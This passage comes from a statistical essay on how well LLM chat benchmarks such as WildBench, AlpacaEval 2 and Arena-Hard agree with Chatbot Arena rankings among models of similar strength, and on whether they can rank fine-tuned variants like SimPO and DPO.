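| WB-Reward, no length penalty | 0.973 | 0.984 | 1 of 15 |
| WB-Score | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0 of 15 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.925 | 0.909 | 1 of 15 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.951 | 0.892 | 1 of 15 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | 0.952 | 0.865 | 2 of 15 |

The last column was calculated by comparing the scores on WildBench's leaderboard with Arena's ranking. Among the top six models, AlpacaEval 2 fell behind WildBench in agreement with Arena, although its plain win rate misordered only one more pair than WB-Reward did.

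With six models, Pearson's correlation depends more on the spacing of the scores than on their order. WB-Score ranked all fifteen pairs correctly but had a lower correlation than WB-Reward, which put Llama 3 70B above Claude 3 Opus. The uncertainty is also large. By the same approximation as before, the 95% interval is 0.86 to 1.00 for WB-Reward and 0.18 to 0.99 for AlpacaEval 2's plain win rate.

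The six models are also a weak test of agreement among similar models, because they span 107 points. Neighbours are 14 to 29 points apart, and only three of the fifteen pairs are within 20 points. Dropping the other eight models halves the standard deviation of the Arena scores, from 78 to 38, whereas in Ramaswamy and colleagues' clusters it fell to less than a third. If WB-Reward and AlpacaEval 2 were each equally good at every level of model strength, the range-restriction formula would still give top-six correlations of only about 0.90 and 0.84. AlpacaEval 2's result is therefore close to what the narrower range should produce. WB-Reward's correlation was higher than predicted, but its interval includes the prediction.

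WildBench's leaderboard makes a stricter test possible. Lin and colleagues limited their comparison to models with scores on every benchmark, which left out nine others that have both an Arena score and a WB-Reward. Adding them gives 23 models and 253 pairs, one of which is tied on Arena. The gap-limited tau for these models, without excluding pairs whose Arena intervals may overlap, is:

| Largest Arena gap | Pairs | Disagreements | Tau between WB-Reward and Arena |
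|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 31 | 9 | 0.42 |
| 34 points | 47 | 13 | 0.45 |
| 50 points | 83 | 16 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 252 | 16 | 0.87 |

WB-Reward correctly ordered all 169 pairs more than 50 points apart and made mistakes only on closer pairs. Its tau of 0.61 on pairs within 50 points is almost the same as Arena-Hard's 0.63 in the fourteen-model example. WildBench's agreement therefore also falls when models are similar, but the six top models included few pairs close enough to show it.

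The pattern of WB-Reward's mistakes also supports the idea that crowding matters more than rank. With the extra models included, the top six have Arena ratings from 1,293 (GPT-4o) to 1,187 (Claude 3 Sonnet), and WB-Reward misorders one pair among them. The next fourteen cover a similar range, from 1,169 to 1,059, but WB-Reward misorders 14 pairs among them, out of 16 overall. Tau is 0.87 for the top six and 0.69 for the next fourteen.

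Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the Arena ratings, but we can't tell which because the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. Even if we drop all 24 pairs of models rated within 12 points of each other, which include six of the sixteen disagreements, tau for pairs within 50 points rises only from 0.61 to 0.66.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

The tests so far used models released no later than 2024. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* covers a newer set of 22, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. It doesn't limit the comparison to similar models, but it shows how well a current version of Arena-Hard agrees with Arena on more recent models and examines several possible reasons for the result.

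The study used Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult user requests and 250 creative writing prompts. Each of the 22 models served in turn as the reference model, or anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with Arena averaged 0.48, ranging from 0.32 with o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. In 2024, the first version of Arena-Hard had a tau of 0.85 on 20 leading models.

The prompts, judge and models all changed between the two results, so the drop can't be attributed only to the models being closer in strength. It does match the lower correlations that Lushtaku and colleagues found in 2026.

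A poor choice of reference explains only part of the low agreement. Five judges also compared all 22 models with one another directly, making 173,250 comparisons each. Tau between these all-pairs rankings and Arena was still only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge. The rankings based on a single reference had an average tau of 0.90 with DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking, so this judge's order was fairly stable even though it differed from the voters'.

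The all-pairs ranking's average agreement with Arena hardly changed between 50 and 750 prompts, although larger samples gave more consistent results. A shortage of prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. The judge may reward different qualities than Arena's voters do, or the prompts may not represent what those voters ask. Uncertainty in the Arena scores could also have lowered agreement if many of the 22 models had similar scores.

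Ranking models against a single reference model takes more prompts, especially if the reference is very strong. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave little information about which of the other models were better. The study counts a prompt as informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. Between 45% and 61% of comparisons were informative, depending on the reference.

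According to the study, if one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons with another, a one-sided statistical test needs 617 informative comparisons to detect the difference 80% of the time. Getting that many would take 1,012 prompts with the best reference and 1,372 with the worst, but the benchmark has only 750.

A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 Arena points, roughly the gap between the first and fifteenth models on the November 2026 leaderboard. If the judge's informative verdicts were as evenly divided as visitors' votes, Arena-Hard v2.0 could not reliably separate even those two models. A judge may be more decisive than the average visitor, so the real requirement could be lower.

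None of these studies includes the models at the top of that leaderboard. The closest comparison is the 2024 result for WB-Reward, which had a tau of 0.45 on pairs within 34 points. A benchmark with that tau would rank about 72% of pairs in the same order as Arena, or 76 of the 105 possible pairs among fifteen models. It is unknown whether a current benchmark would do better or worse on the current leaders, because both the judges and the models have changed.

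### The tests compared

The studies in the table use different coefficients, so the sizes of the falls in different rows can't be compared directly.

| Study and score | Models | Restriction | Wider set | Similar models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlitz and colleagues, average of benchmark pairs | Released by January 2024 | Three tiers | Not directly comparable | Tau just under 0.5, under 0.2 and about 0.3 | Most pairs don't involve Arena |
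| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o on AlpacaEval prompts | 18 | Pairs about 40 points apart | Tau about 0.75 | Tau about 0.50 | One combination, few very close pairs |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, judge consistency | 24 | Three clusters, 81 to 109 points wide | Pearson 0.91 | Pearson 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12 | Six to ten models per cluster |
| Lin and colleagues, WB-Reward | 14 | Top six, 107 points wide | Pearson 0.97 | Pearson 0.98 | Few close pairs |
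| Lin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 14 | Top six, 107 points wide | Pearson 0.95 | Pearson 0.87 | Few close pairs |
| WB-Reward, recalculated from the leaderboard | 23 | Pairs within 50 points | Tau 0.87 | Tau 0.61 | No Arena intervals |
| *Mediocrity is the key*, Arena-Hard v2.0 | 22 | None | Tau 0.48 | Not tested | Not a restricted test |

These results are not independent, because eight of Gao and colleagues' eighteen models are also among Lin and colleagues' fourteen, and all the Arena scores come from the same site's voters. If voters happened to rate one of the shared models unusually high or low, that could produce disagreements in several tests. Qwen1.5 72B, which is in both sets, may be such a case. It accounts for four of WB-Reward's sixteen disagreements, and in each one WildBench ranks it above a model that voters placed slightly higher.

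## Does a lower correlation among similar models show that a benchmark is invalid?

A lower correlation among similar models doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is invalid. A benchmark is valid if it measures what its developers claim, and the correlation can fall even when it does. The benchmark may measure something other than what voters prefer, but its scores may also be too noisy to put close models in order. Arena's own ranking of those models may be unreliable or reflect something other than the quality of their answers. The set of models may also be so small or so alike that a low correlation means little.

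Perlitz and colleagues note that low agreement may just mean that a benchmark's ranking is unstable, though people usually read it as a sign that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Developers need more prompts to fix an unstable ranking, but different prompts or a different judge if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

### How noise limits the correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ and each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma_E$, then

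$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Independent noise in the two sets of scores lowers their correlation by a predictable amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of Arena} \times \text{reliability of the benchmark}}$$

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the square root is the highest correlation one can expect, even from a perfectly valid benchmark.

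Suppose a set of models has a true spread of 15 Arena points, and the standard errors are 5 points for Arena and 15 for the benchmark. Arena's reliability is 225/250, or 0.90, and the benchmark's is 225/450, or 0.50. If the benchmark measures exactly what Arena measures, the expected correlation is

$$1 \times \sqrt{0.90 \times 0.50} = 0.67$$

This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.47, so the benchmark would rank only about 73% of pairs in Arena's order. The same standard errors matter much less when the models differ more:

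| True spread of the models | Reliability of Arena | Reliability of the benchmark | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50 points | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 30 points | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 15 points | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

A developer can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by this limit. With a limit of 0.67, an observed correlation of 0.60 gives an estimate of about 0.89, while 0.30 gives only 0.45. Noise could explain most of the shortfall in the first case but not in the second. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the reliability figures, and in a small set of models it can exceed 1.

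Reliability can disappear among similar models, as it did on Arena-Hard's original leaderboard. LMSYS listed eight models in a row with scores between 22.8 (Claude 2.1) and 24.8 (a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo). Their 95% intervals were about ±2 points, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. The eight scores have a standard deviation of only 0.7, less than noise alone would normally produce, so their order is almost no evidence of which model is better. Across the twenty models LMSYS used to validate the benchmark, the standard deviation was about 18 points and the reliability was above 0.99.

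Most of this noise seems to come from the choice of prompts, not from inconsistency in the judge. When LMSYS had the judge evaluate one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo three times, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. Adding prompts should therefore reduce the noise more than repeating verdicts on the same ones, but halving the benchmark's standard error in the example, from 15 points to 7.5, would take about four times as many prompts. That would raise the limit from 0.67 to 0.85.

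Even two runs of the same test can rank models differently when the scores are close. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, once through the public chat website and once through the API, the connection that software uses. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 on a set of MMLU questions, where scores ranged from about 92% to 96%, compared with 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

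The differences between the two runs are partly systematic. Chat websites add hidden instructions and may use a different version of the model, and scores through the API were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. But differences of a few points can reorder systems that are all within four points of each other, while hardly mattering when scores span fifty points. With only seven systems, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.11 is also wide, from about −0.70 to 0.80.

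### Arena-Hard's measures of agreement and separability

Agreement and separability, LMSYS's alternatives to Spearman's correlation, both use confidence intervals. Separability is the share of model pairs whose benchmark scores have non-overlapping 95% intervals. It measures how often the benchmark clearly separates two models, but not whether it ranks them in the right order.

Agreement does check this. It covers only the pairs that Arena's own intervals separate. A pair counts as +1 if the benchmark's intervals also separate the two models and put them in the same order as Arena, −1 if they separate them in the opposite order, and 0 if they overlap. The score is the average:

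$$\text{agreement} = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs that Arena separates. Of these, the benchmark separates $C$ in the same order as Arena and $D$ in the opposite order. A benchmark that separated none of these pairs would score 0, and one that separated all of them in the same order as Arena would score 1.

| Benchmark | Spearman | Agreement | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
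| MT-Bench | 91.3% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 90.8% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 94.1% | 89.1% | 87.4% |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus as judge | 77.0% | 66.7% | 83.7% |

The text of LMSYS's post gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, but according to the post's own table that is its separability.

MT-Bench's low agreement with Arena comes from noise, so it is no evidence that MT-Bench measures the wrong thing. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and a separability of 22.6% means that MT-Bench separated 43 of them. Arena separated about 163, and MT-Bench's agreement score of 26.1% also corresponds to about 43 of those. MT-Bench therefore seems to have put every pair it separated in Arena's order, and its score is low only because it left so many pairs undecided, which is unsurprising for such a short benchmark.

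Arena-Hard has the opposite problem when Claude 3 Opus replaces GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its separability hardly changes, so the ranking is almost as precise, but its agreement with Arena falls by more than 20 percentage points. The published percentages imply that, of the pairs Arena separated, Arena-Hard confidently ranked at least a dozen in the opposite order, compared with nine at most under GPT-4 Turbo. More prompts would not correct this, because Claude 3 Opus's judgments differ from the voters'. LMSYS found that it was more lenient than GPT-4 Turbo about errors in code and mathematics.

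The agreement score favors confident rankings, but LMSYS warned that these can be wrong. It therefore also used the average and variance of each benchmark's resampled scores to calculate the probability that one model was better than another. LMSYS compared these probabilities with Arena's order using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Arena-Hard scored 0.07 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 0.17 with Claude 3 Opus.

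MT-Bench scored 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11, which reverses their order on agreement. MT-Bench's forecasts were cautious, while more of AlpacaEval's were confident and wrong. As a baseline, LMSYS also scored the ranking from a random sample of 20,000 human votes, or about 2,000 per model, and got 0.08. Arena-Hard therefore predicted the full Arena ranking about as well as this sample did.

These measures account for noise but not for the spread in model strength. LMSYS describes the twenty models as the "top-20" that were also on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, but they range from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B and Vicuna-33B. Arena separated 86% of the pairs, so most were easy to rank. Adding more weak models would raise both agreement and separability, just as it raises Kendall's tau. To test a benchmark on models of similar strength, a developer would need to calculate agreement only for pairs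 within a set number of Arena points.

### Errors in the Arena ranking

Arena is the standard in all these comparisons, but its ranking is least certain for the similar models that a restricted test keeps. Suppose every Arena score has a standard error of 5 points, as Gemini 4 Carbon's had in November 2026. If two models score 5 points apart, voters truly prefer the higher-scoring one only about 76% of the time. At 10 points this rises to about 92%, and at 20 points to over 99%. A perfect benchmark would therefore disagree with Arena on roughly a quarter of the pairs that are 5 points apart.

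A small test on the live site had a similar result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling its organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had intervals of about ±21 points, so a 17-point difference is not surprising. If models with so few votes had a true spread of 15 points, the reliability of Arena's scores would be only about 0.65.

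Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They used a formula to estimate each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the first and second models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In each of those votes, one of these two models had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets are very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one has a large effect.

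This is a worst case, because ordinary chance wouldn't remove exactly those two votes. The result also depends as much on how close the two models are as on Arena itself. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. In a set of human votes on MT-Bench's questions, which covered only six models, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Still, Huang and colleagues found that confidence intervals don't fully protect against the problem. In some of the rankings they studied, the intervals put one model alone in first place, but it lost that position after they removed a small share of the votes.

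#### What excluding overlapping pairs rules out

A lack of votes is very unlikely to explain the fall in agreement that Gao and colleagues found, because they excluded pairs of models with overlapping Arena intervals. Even when two intervals of equal width only just fail to overlap, the chance that the votes rank the models in the wrong order is about 1 in 350.

The rule doesn't remove the benchmark's own noise, because it allows the benchmark's intervals to overlap. When GPT-4o was the judge, it compared each pair of models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which gives the win rate a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points, or about 12 Arena points. If GPT-4o is about as decisive as Arena's voters, noise of this size would reverse roughly 5% of pairs that are 10 to 40 points apart, but GPT-4o and the voters disagreed on about 25% of them.

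Most of those disagreements are therefore probably real differences between what the judge rewards on AlpacaEval's prompts and what visitors reward on their own prompts. The estimate depends on the judge's decisiveness and on a small number of pairs, so the true share due to noise could be higher. It also doesn't show which benchmark is at fault. Arena's confidence intervals measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. If something other than quality consistently influences the votes enough to put models in the wrong order, collecting more votes will narrow the intervals without correcting the order.

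#### Formatting

Formatting is one such influence, although it may also make answers more useful. *What Wins a Vote?* estimated how model ratings on the French voting site Compar:IA would change after adjusting for differences in how answers were presented. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to an 18-point lead on Arena's scale. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds, or about 27 points. Each figure is large compared with the 34 points that separated Arena's top fifteen models in November 2026.

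Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, yet the ratings before and after the adjustment had a Pearson correlation of 0.985. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and the correlation was still 0.93. The correlation across all models can therefore be high even when models with similar ratings change rank substantially, and even when both rankings come from the same votes.

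A benchmark that ignores formatting would disagree with voters mostly about models of similar strength, so its correlation with the votes among those models would be low. Whether that makes it invalid depends on what its developers claim it measures. If they claim it predicts votes, ignoring formatting is a flaw, because formatting affects votes. If they claim it measures how helpful the answers are, the benchmark may be right and the votes wrong. The French data don't show which is right, because the adjusted ranking didn't match tests of capability any better than the original ranking did.

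#### Selective submission

Developers can also affect Arena's rankings by choosing which version of a model to publish. Singh and colleagues report that Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but they disclose this and used public voting data for much of the analysis.

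Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the winner's strength. The highest of 27 independent scores for identical models would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 11 points, as in the experiment with identical copies, that is about 22 points. The paper also simulates this effect but reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

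New votes after the release would remove the part of the advantage that came from luck, but not any part that came from the developer picking a version with a more popular style. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that did about equally well in their internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097 on Arena, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap, so chance could explain some or all of that difference.

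Selective submission should lower Arena's agreement with a benchmark that developers haven't optimised for, but it could raise agreement with one built from Arena's prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while it gained little on other tasks. If developers train on such data, their models may do better on both Arena and Arena-Hard, and the two would agree partly because of that training.

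#### Related models

Related models are a smaller problem for the order of the ranking. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Arena's votes between two versions of one model imply a rating gap 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so a 40-point gap between them splits votes like a gap of about 55 points between unrelated models. The ratio is 1.26 for different sizes of one generation. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%.

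Correcting for this in the 2024 votes changed the average model's score by only 2 points and the most affected model's by 8, and no two related models changed order. This effect is therefore unlikely to explain why a benchmark ranks close pairs differently from Arena. If anything, a test limited to pairs with small Arena gaps will include some related models that voters can separate more easily than expected from their scores.

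### How uncertain is a correlation from a few models?

Lin and colleagues' top six models gave Arena-Hard a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with Arena. To put an interval around a correlation $r$ from $n$ models, the usual method converts it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}}$$

With six models, the standard error of $z$ is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. The unrounded correlation of 0.909 gives a $z$ of 1.52, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.39 to 2.65, which corresponds to correlations from 0.37 to 0.99. That range covers both a nearly perfect benchmark and one that would be of little use for choosing between close models.

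For the full set of fourteen models, the correlation was 0.93, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.98. The small drop to 0.91 among the top six therefore doesn't show that agreement stays high among the best models. Even a drop to 0.50 would not have shown that agreement falls sharply, because the interval would have run from about −0.53 to 0.93.

Testing more models narrows the interval, but slowly. A correlation of 0.91 has an interval from 0.78 to 0.96 with twenty models and from 0.84 to 0.95 with fifty. The invented benchmarks A and B had correlations of 0.74 and 0.36 among similar models because only A measured voters' specific preferences. A developer would need about 27 models of similar strength to have an 80% chance of showing that A's correlation is above 0.36, and few published tests have had that many.

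A developer who finds a lower correlation among similar models should compare the drop with the one that range restriction alone would predict. The choice of models can also exaggerate the drop, since a developer could try the top five, top six and top ten and report whichever correlation is lowest. Choosing the groups before looking at the results would prevent this.

High agreement among models of similar strength is easier to interpret than low agreement. Perlitz and colleagues note that a benchmark that agrees well with its reference on such models must also be fairly reliable, since noise would have lowered the correlation. High agreement in one group of five or six models could still be luck, so it needs to appear in several separate groups.

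### BenchBench's advice on choosing models

Perlitz and colleagues turned their recommendations into BenchBench, a software package for comparing benchmarks. They advise developers to use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole available range of sizes, designs and training methods. They also recommend replacing a single reference such as Arena with an average of several suitable benchmarks.

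Following this advice makes the results much more stable. The average standard deviation of the agreement scores across repeated comparisons was 0.31 before the changes, 0.20 after choosing the models as recommended, and 0.10 after applying all the recommendations.

However, a stable estimate can still be misleading. Drawing models from the whole range also raises the correlation, which explains part of the stability because a correlation near 1 has little room to vary. With twenty models, the interval around benchmark B's pooled correlation of 0.96 is only about 0.08 wide, while the interval around its restricted correlation of 0.36 runs from −0.10 to 0.69.

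Averaging several references has a similar problem. It reduces noise, but it also averages out whatever is specific to each reference and leaves mostly general strength. That suits a benchmark meant to measure overall ability, but for a chat benchmark meant to predict votes, it could remove the preferences that the comparison is supposed to test. Perlitz and colleagues say that the references should match the purpose of the comparison, which here would mean combining Arena with other sites where people vote.

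One solution to the inflated agreement in broad samples is to report agreement at several levels of granularity, with results for groups of adjacent models alongside those for the random set. Averaging over many such groups makes the results steadier, but overlapping groups share models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

The original version of the method doesn't adjust for reliability, though Perlitz and colleagues list that adjustment as necessary future work. Without it, a low correlation for groups of five models could mean that the benchmark is noisy or that it is invalid. BenchBench's reports include several levels of granularity, but its public leaderboard of benchmarks uses random sets of 20 models by default. A benchmark's position on that leaderboard mostly reflects how well it ranks models of mixed strength, so anyone who wants to compare models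 of similar strength needs the detailed report.

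## Can these benchmarks rank fine-tuned versions of the same base model?

The published correlations between chat benchmarks and Arena don't show that the benchmarks can rank fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Developers validate the benchmarks on models that range from about 2 billion parameters to the frontier, then use them to compare training methods applied to a single base model. Most of the correlation across the wider range comes from differences in general strength, which are small among versions of one base model. The available evidence suggests that the benchmarks detect large improvements but give different estimates of the size of those improvements, and that they often rank similar methods in different orders.

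A typical example comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, who introduced a training method and compared it with eight others on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All nine methods learn from preferences between answers. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, and trains the model to favour the better one more strongly than it did before training. SimPO leaves out the comparison with the earlier model and uses each answer's average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word). It minimizes

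$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

averaged over the training pairs. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer should win. Without the division by length, the model learned to write longer but worse answers.

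### Llama 3 8B with SimPO

AlpacaEval 2 ranked the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B above Llama 3 70B, a model almost nine times its size. WildBench and Arena-Hard ranked it below the 70B model. The last column shows how far SimPO moved the small model towards the large one:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | With SimPO | Llama 3 70B | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 190% |
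| WB-Reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 64% |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 56% |
| Arena score | 1,144 | None | 1,213 | Unknown |

SimPO improved the model on all four measures, but the size of the improvement varies greatly between them, even though each had a Spearman correlation above 0.92 with Arena over the fourteen mixed models. The two original Llama models are 69 Arena points apart. If SimPO's Arena gain were the same fraction of that gap as its gain on WB-Score, it would be 39 points. Using the fraction from AlpacaEval, it would be 131 points, enough to put an 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4 Turbo.

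Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge. Most AlpacaEval prompts ask for information, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. In their results, the SimPO version matched Llama 3 70B on information-seeking and creative tasks but was weaker overall. Length control isn't the cause, because the SimPO version also led on AlpacaEval's plain win rate, by 40.5% to 33.2%.

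This explanation is plausible, but the table has no Arena score for the SimPO version, which would be needed to confirm it. WildBench's ranking isn't independent evidence either, because the judges in all three benchmarks may share a bias towards something SimPO teaches, which would make all four measures overstate the gain.

Small differences between published scores also warrant caution. Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 26.0% for the original Llama 3 8B, while the WildBench table lists 22.9% for the same model. Many papers claim gains no larger than this 3.1-point difference.

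### Gemma 2 9B with SimPO

Meng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO, which raised its score on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%. In Arena's rankings, which are based on visitors' votes, the model moved from 36th to 25th place as of 16 September 2024 and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Like the benchmark scores, the votes therefore indicate that training improved the model.

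The model's 25th place on the Arena leaderboard doesn't support an improvement as large as the one AlpacaEval measured. Its 72.4% win rate on AlpacaEval, against a version of GPT-4 Turbo, corresponds to a lead of about 168 Arena points, which would almost certainly have put it near the top of the leaderboard. AlpacaEval's prompts are easier than many of those on Arena, which could account for part of the difference. AlpacaEval's judge may also have rewarded the new style more than people did.

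A change in rank can't be converted into points, because it depends on how close the neighboring models' scores are. The result also concerns one large improvement, so it doesn't show whether AlpacaEval could distinguish SimPO from a slightly better or worse method applied to the same model.

### Nine methods on one base

The results for Mistral 7B allow only a partial test of this because they include no human votes. We can still check whether AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank the nine training methods in the same order. If both benchmarks measure what voters prefer, their rankings should agree, apart from noise.

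Meng and colleagues used two starting points: a version of Mistral 7B with only basic fine-tuning, and the chat version that its developer had released, called Mistral 7B Instruct. The table gives Kendall's tau between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, adjusted for ties, with the fourteen mixed models from WildBench for comparison:

| Models compared | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Plain AlpacaEval |
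|---|---|---|
| Fourteen mixed models | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Nine methods, basic fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Nine methods, Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.14 | 0.59 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard put 87 of 90 untied pairs in the same order for the mixed models, but only 15 of 35 for the fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B Instruct.

Noise explains part of the disagreement, since several methods are within a point of each other. But even among the sixteen pairs of methods at least two points apart on both benchmarks, seven rank in opposite orders. SimPO ranked first or second on both benchmarks, but the method that gained the most over the starting model differed between them, as did the order of many of the others.

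Response length seems to affect the rankings. CPO, one of the nine methods, came first on Arena-Hard and second on plain AlpacaEval, but eighth on length-controlled AlpacaEval. This version of Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. AlpacaEval's correction may have removed a bias that plain AlpacaEval shares with Arena-Hard, or it may have penalized fuller answers that people would have liked. Nine methods are too few to estimate tau precisely, and only people's votes could show which order is right.

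### What the length correction does

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, reference $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted chance that the model wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

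The $\theta$ terms represent the models' overall quality, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing the length difference by its standard deviation, $s$, puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term allows for the prompt's difficulty, $d_x$, which may affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the 805 prompts.

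Across 38 models, the length correction raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction was also tested by instructing individual models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Depending on the instruction, the reference model's plain win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

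The second test is more relevant to fine-tuning, because it uses the same model throughout and changes only how it answers. The correction removed much of the effect of length, but not all of it. GPT-4-0613's length-controlled win rate still varied from 21.6% to 33.8%, and Claude 2.1's from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful.

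### Does the higher correlation show that small gains are detectable?

Researchers cite the increase in correlation when they use AlpacaEval to compare training methods. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, mentions it when introducing the benchmark. But the increase may be due to chance, since Dubois and colleagues tested it and got a p-value of 0.07. Even if it is real, it is weak evidence that AlpacaEval can compare training methods.

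Much of the reordering was between models from different developers. Proprietary models tended to write shorter answers and rose in the ranking. GPT-4-0613 gained 20 places, while several open models fine-tuned on preferences fell by eight. Correcting those positions can raise the pooled correlation without making the benchmark better at comparing two versions of one model. In the table above, length control raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena-Hard on the mixed models and lowered it on the versions of Mistral 7B Instruct.

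Many training pipelines use a reward model to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score higher. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model learns to be wordy. DPO has the same problem, and R-DPO is designed to prevent it. R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers in a pair, so that the model learns less from pairs in which the better answer is also longer.

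The benchmarks don't agree on whether this helps:

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Basic fine-tuning | Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 16.1 |

A win rate of about 27% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, so the half-point gain on Mistral 7B Instruct is well within sampling error. The 2.3-point gain in the other setup is larger, but Arena-Hard shows a loss of about the same size.

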